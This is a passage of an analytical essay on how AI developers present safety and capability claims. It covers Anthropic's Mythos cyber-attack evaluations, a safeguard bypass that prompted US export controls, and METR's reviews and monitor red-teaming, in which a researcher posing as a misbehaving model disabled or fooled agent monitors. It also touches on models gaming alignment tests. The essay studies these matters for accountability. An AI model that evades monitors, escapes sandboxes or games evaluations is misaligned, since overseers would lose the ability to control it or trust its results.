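The simulation also leaves out much of what protects a real company. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, the usual defensive tools are missing, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In its paper on the simulations, quoted by a commenter on dgavey's forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI said that a model that completes more steps while triggering many alerts may be less of a threat than a quieter one. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given access, and said it could not be sure whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

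Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. Anthropic's system card reports similar limits from outside testing of an early version, which, for example, failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. The Glasswing launch page mentions none of these limits, so it would have left readers with a more frightening picture than the fairly accurate one in the system card.

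The limits lasted only until May, when UK AISI tested a newer version of the model that completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few runs, the increase from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. Completing "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had done, is better evidence of improvement.

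OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April and was on general sale, made a large jump too. UK AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the two models' gains among the largest AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI has since run Chinese open-weight models on the same simulation, and planned to add another, Kimi K3.

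### The charge that danger sells

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and had a competing product to sell, called the launch "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The $100 million was the most that Anthropic would give away in credits, though free credits are also a common way to win customers who will pay later. By Schneier's account, OpenAI responded to the Mythos launch by announcing that it had an equally frightening model and would not release it to the general public either.

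Other critics had no rival AI model of their own. In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) asked why people who say that AI might destroy humanity keep making it, and found a plausible answer in a column by Brian Phillips of The Ringer. Phillips wrote that wildly overwrought claims, many about how destructive its products could be, had driven the industry from the beginning. He called withholding a product as too dangerous "a move the industry has pulled before". On this view, the warning is meant to persuade investors and corporate buyers that a system able to bring down a power grid could surely manage their accounts. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, quoted a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the human role in its discoveries was unclear. The sceptic accused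 Anthropic of planting "seeds in the hype garden". Marcus added that AI does not have to be generally intelligent to do harm.

The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the episode left many people with the impression that AI companies call their models "too dangerous to release" to get attention. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

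In both cases, the developer alone decided what was too dangerous, publicised the decision, and released the model or a close relative within the year. The evidence was very different. In 2019, OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text, which is hard to test in advance. Anthropic could point to specific flaws that the software's maintainers had confirmed by fixing them, and a government institute tested the model and published its findings. The lack of a disaster is only weak evidence that the danger never existed, because there would also be no disaster if the staged release worked and defenders fixed the flaws first.

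The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that the launch was "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and that it had worked, because reporters repeated the company's talking points without questioning them. But he also wrote that the models really were better at cyberattacks, and that the people panicking were right about the problem even if nobody could predict the timing. This seems the most sensible of the criticisms, because Anthropic's warning could be true even if the company profited from it.

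Schneier was harsher in a later post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written after Anthropic published a progress report on Glasswing. He objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed and that the company was asking everyone to trust it about the rest. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. In April, Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes of many flaw reports as a partial solution. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it lets the company prove later that it had the document on that date. But nobody can use it to check today whether the flaw is real or how serious it is.

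Some independent observers sided with Anthropic, including the developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin faced complaints that an explainer video had been too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that they had been at 50/50.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

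In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the most thorough attempt to settle the matter. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills in Anthropic's claim separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of the Mythos gain came from four sets of tests, one built by Anthropic and another by UK AISI, so Anthropic's own tests contribute to the result, but it does not depend on them.

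Epoch AI also worked out why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of the comparisons used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The April version, which the Glasswing partners received, was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher.

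The evidence is weaker for finding flaws. No unsaturated benchmark measured this skill directly, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free credits. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

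Two pieces of evidence suggest that it might. The security company AISLE showed small, cheap models some of the code from Anthropic's showcase examples, and they recognised several of the flaws. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of finding flaws. AISLE replies that cheap models can be run on all of the code. Whether that works depends on how many false alarms they raise, because a model that flags ten harmless lines for every real flaw would overwhelm the people who have to check them.

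The other piece of software is curl, a data-transfer tool built into many other programs. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools. Curl was a hard test because others had already searched its code for flaws, but this is one of the few reports from people who had tried other tools on the same code.

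The companies in Glasswing were more enthusiastic. Mozilla rated the model as good as elite security researchers, but noted that it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that AI models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI warned against treating these companies as neutral, since they had partnered with Anthropic and received free credits. Its best guess was that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. It concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that making them widely available would force defenders to fix flaws much faster.

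Anthropic's own engineers had made a similar point at launch. *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), a technical post published that day, advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to use existing models such as Opus 4.6, which it called extremely competent at finding flaws but much less effective at exploiting them. In May, the engineers wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks had concerned them most and was one of the main reasons for restricting it.

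The reason for the restriction is well supported. But the launch page opened with the thousands of flaws found, the claim outsiders have had the most trouble confirming. Finding a 27-year-old bug makes a better story than exploiting known ones more reliably. If Anthropic oversold anything, it was this claim, and Schneier fairly complains that the press now treats it as common knowledge that Mythos is better at finding flaws.

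### Whether withholding the model was a costly signal

Defenders of Anthropic often answer the marketing charge by pointing to the money it gave up. For nine weeks it did not sell its best model to the public, even though it was competing with OpenAI, which was selling GPT-5.5. They argue that words alone prove little, but a company that gives up sales must mean what it says.

Economists would call this a costly signal. For such a signal to be informative, sending it has to be worthwhile for an honest sender and not for a bluffer. Let G be the value of the publicity and H the value to the company of avoiding harm and blame. A developer with a truly dangerous model, which would lose sales of S<sub>d</sub> by withholding it, does better to withhold if

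G + H > S<sub>d</sub>.

A developer with an ordinary model that it only pretends is dangerous would lose sales of S<sub>o</sub>, and would also face an expected loss E from the chance that someone exposes the bluff. It does better to withhold if

G > S<sub>o</sub> + E.

But S<sub>o</sub> is probably smaller than S<sub>d</sub>. An ordinary model would not have sold much better than what the company already offers, so a bluffer loses little revenue by withholding it. Lost revenue is therefore poor evidence that a model is powerful. The deterrent to bluffing is the risk of exposure, E.

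Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview is credible mainly because Anthropic let others check it. It gave the model to about 50 organisations with their own security experts, including Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products. It also gave access to UK AISI, which published its own scores. If Mythos Preview had been no better than Opus 4.6, those scores would have shown it within weeks.

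Anthropic may also have lost fewer sales than it appears. When Fable 5 came out in June, the company planned to drop it from subscription plans after two weeks and charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. If Anthropic was short of computing power in June, it may not have been able to serve many more customers in April with a model that cost 2.5 times as much. No one has published an estimate of the lost revenue.

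Anthropic could have sincerely believed the danger was real, even if it also saw that a restricted launch would bring good publicity and was short of computing power. But the same facts fit a more cynical account nearly as well, so they can't establish its motive. A quieter launch would have been better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic could have formed its partnerships privately and let UK AISI announce the capability, which would have warned defenders and given the company much less to gain.

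### The export-control order

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the warning had a consequence that Anthropic had not planned. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, noted that this came at a bad time for the company, which had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

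Some people thought Anthropic had only itself to blame. Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Girnus said Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand".

By Anthropic's account, the immediate cause of the order to suspend access to Fable 5 was a failed safeguard rather than a high score for hacking. The company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner.

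Anthropic also argued that the failure was trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the demonstration did not show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than products already on sale. But Anthropic chose the comparison and had a large stake in the result, and the government has not published its own analysis. A successful bypass also shows only the minimum that a bypass makes possible, so an official might reasonably have worried that someone who got past the safeguards on an easy task would soon get past them on a hard one.

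That worry had some basis. At launch, Anthropic had disclosed that UK AISI, in brief testing, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. In its statement on the order three days later, Anthropic said that no tester had yet found one, but did not mention UK AISI's progress.

The high hacking scores still mattered because they determined how serious a way around the safeguards would be. Bypassing an ordinary chatbot's safeguards embarrasses its developer, but a bypass becomes a matter for export controls only if people believe the model is dangerous without them, and Anthropic had spent two months telling people so. The launch had already changed attitudes in Washington. In May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI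 testing as White House pivots toward safety* described as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured speed. Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026) linked some of the official interest to Mythos, and an executive order on advanced AI followed on June 2.

Another possible explanation is political. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon any lawful use of them. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had accused it of a regulatory strategy "based on fear-mongering". Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, told his followers that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.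 The government's concern was not only with Anthropic, since DW reported that it also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, though this was a request rather than an order.

The official reason for lifting the controls does little to explain why they were imposed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them. Lutnick's statement gave no test result or threshold. Between the order and its withdrawal, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the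 public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

The 19 days without its best models surely hurt Anthropic more visibly than the restricted launch had. They do not make the April warning more credible, though, because harm to the sender counts as a signal only if the sender expects and accepts it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic foresaw the order, and the company called the affair a misunderstanding. Developers now know that the government may act if they announce a dangerous model, which makes a prominent warning riskier and so more believable. That risk also gives a developer with alarming results a reason to say less about them.

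Anthropic continued to make public claims about its models' capabilities and safeguards. In the post announcing that the controls were gone, it said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 offered attackers no such advantage. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

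## Outside evaluators named in product launches

Anthropic's remark that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" was more persuasive than praise from its own staff would have been, but customers heard it from Anthropic, which chose what to pass on. Arrangements with outside evaluators vary a lot between evaluations, and they are looser than the crash tests or aircraft inspections that readers may imagine when a developer names an evaluator.

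### The terms of an outside test

The developer usually picks the evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, so they cannot own shares in the company. UK AISI answers to the British government, but it also relies on developers to give it their models before release.

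Evaluators' access varies widely. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, received other internal material and written answers, and interviewed staff. In its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR used a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages withheld from the public.

Also in March, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to a June progress report by METR (2026). But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors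 very hard to disable. A company could accurately quote that conclusion in a launch, even though a critic could also accurately quote the researcher's success.

METR runs on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it discloses on its website that it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. UK AISI is one of its funders. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could probably keep operating without a developer's goodwill. But it would still need developers to give it access to unreleased models.

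Control over publication has changed the most. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the text.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long exercise on the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Each company could choose which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

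Anthropic loosened its own terms in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It gave up the right to veto what they publish, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms come from Anthropic's statements, quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

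The new terms are a real improvement, but Anthropic still has a lot of control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published three weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust, just as readers of a system card have to trust the developer.

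### What evaluators say their work is not

METR has objected to people overstating its role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight, partly because there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release.

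UK AISI does not aim to designate any system as "safe". When it tested Mythos Preview, for instance, it gave no verdict on whether Anthropic should sell the model. The institute also publishes findings that no developer would want to advertise. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

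In a September 2026 call to slow AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators working inside a company to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom, Gyges suspects, work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies".

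Gyges also regards free tokens as payment, since the companies sell tokens. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR from the start.

The point about authority seems the strongest, because it would hold even if METR's staff had no friends in the industry. The point about social ties is harder to assess. Friendship could soften a review without anyone noticing, but METR has published several conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic.

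### METR's review of the August risk report

The review that METR published on October 20, 2026 came from an earlier and weaker arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, ran no new tests of the models, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to cut the text. After feedback from the company, METR changed some wording and improved part of its methodology but did not change its conclusions.

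METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But METR based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

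The reason for agreeing matters because the chance of a catastrophe depends roughly on three things:

risk = chance of harmful aims × chance the model could carry them out × chance nobody stops it.

Suppose the three chances are 20%, 1% and 50%. The risk is then 0.1%, mainly because the model has only a 1% chance of being able to carry out such a plan. If that chance rises to 20% for a later model, the risk rises to 2%, even though the model is no worse aligned and the safeguards are no weaker. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreement based on limited capabilities can stop holding within a few releases. METR assessed models as they stood in mid-July, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared.

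Anthropic also left examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples, which were in the internal version, led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone evade it, but withholding them also made the company look better.

METR has reached a similar verdict in three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026:

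| Review published | Subject | Did METR agree with the risk rating? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | Yes, very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Yes, low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November | Automated research, August report | Yes, low | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

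Anyone who quotes only the third column has three endorsements. The fourth makes them much less comforting.

The May review is the clearest example of METR accepting a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

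The review also prompted changes. METR published two versions, one about the report it first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's planned corrections, and advised people to read the first. This was useful advice because once a company has corrected its report, the outside review can look like approval of a document that was always sound.

In November, METR considered whether AI was automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a capability level meant to alert the company before the danger becomes acute.

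Anthropic describes these reviews in more general terms. Its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), stated that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and then announced "an independent review by METR". In its October 2026 announcement, Anthropic mentioned working with METR on several reviews over the past year to help argue that it wanted to be publicly accountable. That passage does not mention that in May METR had found the evidence inadequate.

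The announcement came out five days before the October review, so it could not have described that review's findings, and Anthropic did not misstate the earlier ones. But someone who reads only that METR has reviewed the risk reports will probably assume that METR was satisfied with them. Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the October review in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, and a launch post would have room for a summary of that length.

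### The time-horizon chart

METR's best-known work is a chart, and other people use it more freely than they use METR's reviews. METR introduced the measure behind it, the time horizon, in March 2025 to track how soon AI systems might be able to do dangerous things on their own. It collects tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

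p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The choice of one half makes the number easy to misread. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours and b is 1. It would then succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. An investor who hears "eight hours" may picture an employee who can work all day without supervision, but the model would fail half of its eight-hour tasks. The estimate also depends on how METR fits the curve, and METR has published technical notes on this.

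METR uses the time horizon to assess risk. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 informed its view of that model's abilities in the March sabotage review. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported METR's estimate of about two hours and 15 minutes for the model. METR judged that a model at that level was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research or escaping human control.

In January 2026 *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm with stakes in AI companies, cited METR's finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. It projected that agents would be able to do a century of expert work by 2037. METR had measured tasks of minutes and hours, so most of that forecast is extrapolation. Sequoia could present METR's data as a sign of progress without distorting it, because longer time horizons make autonomous agents both riskier and more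 useful.

The November assessment of research at Anthropic can also be read in two ways. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The story presents this as an embarrassment, but a shareholder might see it as good news. Anthropic evidently thought some of the underlying evidence would be valuable to its competitors.

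### Why bad results can stay hidden

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, nearly all sellers will reveal unfavourable information without being forced to. Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that every developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers know this. If nobody published, buyers would assume that each model had the average score, 50, so every developer with a higher score would publish. Buyers would then lower their guess about a silent developer to 25, the average of the unpublished scores. Every developer above 25 would then publish, the guess would fall to 12.5, and so on until buyers assumed that any silent developer had a score of about zero.

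On this reasoning, a market would need no disclosure law. But buyers have to know that a developer has a score to hide. Ronald Dye worked out in 1985 what happens when they do not. Suppose that only half of developers have run the test, and that the others have no way to prove they haven't. A developer that has run the test will keep quiet if its score is below some cut-off t. At the cut-off it gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average score that buyers expect from a silent developer:

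t = (½ × 50 + ½ × t/100 × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t/100).

The numerator adds up the scores of the silent developers, both those that never ran the test, whose average is 50, and those that ran it and scored below t, whose average is t/2. The denominator is the share of all developers that are silent. Solving for t gives about 41. A developer that scored 20 can therefore stay silent, and buyers will treat it as if it had scored 41. If 90% of developers had run the test, the cut-off would drop to 24, because buyers would have more reason to suspect that a silent developer was hiding a low score.

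AI safety is closer to Dye's case than to Grossman and Milgrom's. A test may be missing from a system card because the model did badly, because the test was expensive, or because it had become too easy. Anthropic gives the last two reasons for leaving tests out. Buyers can't tell which reason applies. METR's redaction statements help because readers learn from them when something important is missing, though not what it is. A public register where developers had to list tests before running them would go further. Medical journals have long asked for similar registration of clinical trials.

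A developer can also mislead buyers without hiding a bad result on any particular test, by running several and publishing the best. Suppose a model's true safety score is 70, and that each of three honest but imprecise tests gives 60, 70 or 80 with equal probability. One test would give the right answer on average. But the chance that at least one of the three gives 80 is

1 − (2/3)<sup>3</sup> = 19/27,

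or about 70%. The best of the three averages 76.7. A safer competitor with a true score of 75 that ran only one such test would average 75 and look worse. Every number in the comparison would be an honest result from an honest tester. Buyers could correct for the selection if they knew that there had been three tests, but usually they see only the one that the developer published.

### The lesson of credit ratings

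Something like this happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid agencies to rate their bonds, and could ask several for a preliminary opinion before deciding which rating to buy. In a 2009 paper, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Issuers gain little by shopping around for ratings of simple bonds, because the agencies mostly agree, but opinions of a complicated bundle of mortgages differ more, and the most favourable one will be further from the truth. Investors who do not allow for this selection will pay too much.

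*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models credit rating agencies that can be dishonest. In the model, an agency is paid only if the issuer uses its rating. An agency can gain by inflating a rating, but it risks its reputation if the bond later fails. It inflates ratings more when many investors take them at face value. Competition between agencies can make things worse, because an issuer that dislikes one rating can buy another. One remedy is to pay the agency in advance and publish the rating automatically.

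Skreta and Veldkamp's argument applies well to AI evaluation. A model's alignment is at least as hard to judge as a bundle of mortgages, so careful evaluators will often disagree, and a developer can choose which of them to quote. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's argument applies less well to METR, which takes no fee that a developer could withhold, although a developer can still withhold access. A developer may respond to a harsh review by inviting a different evaluator next time, and Anthropic already works with several. This makes Anthropic's decision to give up its veto especially important. It can still choose whom to invite, but it can no longer block publication after seeing METR's conclusion.

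### A proposed clearinghouse

In September 2026 Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Their memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), points out that nobody relies on carmakers' own assessments of crash safety, while claims about AI still rest on tests by the developers or by firms they select. The proposal has four parts:

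1. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
3. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system and help new auditors enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

The fourth part directly addresses ratings shopping. An auditor that gets its next job from the clearinghouse has less reason to please the developer, and the developer cannot look for a more lenient auditor. But assignment alone does not stop a company from withholding a bad result. The clearinghouse would also have to publish every audit it arranges, or at least announce that the audit took place.

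A voluntary scheme may also attract mainly the developers that expect to do well. Making the list of members public would reduce this problem, because everyone could see who had stayed out, and Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning suggests that buyers would think less of those companies. This would work less well if a developer had a respectable excuse for staying out, such as an existing arrangement with METR.

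The lack of agreed standards is a more serious problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published three days before the memo, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Accreditation could then certify that an auditor had followed a procedure without showing that the procedure detects anything, and developers would probably still advertise it in launch posts.

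Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules that accountants have to follow. Rules that strict might exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, but looser rules would leave the clearinghouse choosing from much the same small group that developers choose from now. More money would ease the shortage over time. Access may be harder to arrange, because Anthropic opened its offices to METR only after a year of smaller reviews, and an assigned auditor would have no such history with the developer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests besides access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

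Garcia and Siegel Singh acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. They argue that the government should therefore oversee private auditors rather than do the testing itself. But a government that can order CAISI to stop publishing evaluations could also pressure a clearinghouse, unless Congress protected it by law.

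In October the Federation of American Scientists also published a narrower plan, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), for the classified hacking benchmarks that the government uses to decide which models it wants to see before release. The director of the National Security Agency now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities and trained staff, which would limit the extra cost and delay. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. As long as the benchmarks stay classified, customers could not check a developer's account of its model's results.

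## Safety figures in sales and investor documents, and the law on misleading claims

The law on misleading claims gives some protection to customers who cannot check a developer's figures. The best-documented case involves Pieces Technologies, a small medical software company in Dallas, rather than a frontier developer. Its generative AI product drafts summaries of hospital patients' care inside their electronic records. In September 2024 the company settled with the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, over the error rates it had advertised to hospitals.

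### The Texas case over hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. On its website, Pieces Technologies advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, according to the law firm Troutman (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals used its product. Pieces had also announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate applied to whole summaries, fewer than 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination.

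It remains unclear how Pieces calculated the rates, and the method greatly affects what they mean. For example, if a summary contains 50 statements and the rate applies to each statement, as many as one summary in 2,000 could contain a severe error, or about 2,700 of the 5.4 million. The figure also depends on which errors the company called severe.

A very low rate takes a lot of checking to establish. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n summaries is

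(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, the chance of finding none in a sample falls to 5% only when the sample reaches about 300,000 summaries. A company that checked 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the advertised figure. Pieces had produced enough summaries to check 300,000, but someone would have had to compare each one with the patient's record. An automatic checker could do this faster, but any severe errors it missed would lower the measured error rate.

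Paxton's office called the rates "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces denied any violation and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case did not establish the true rate or show that Pieces had deceived anyone.

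The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement included none. Pieces agreed either to define the metrics in its advertising and explain how it calculates them, or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also disclose any known risk of error, according to State AG Report. The agreement runs for five years, though the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

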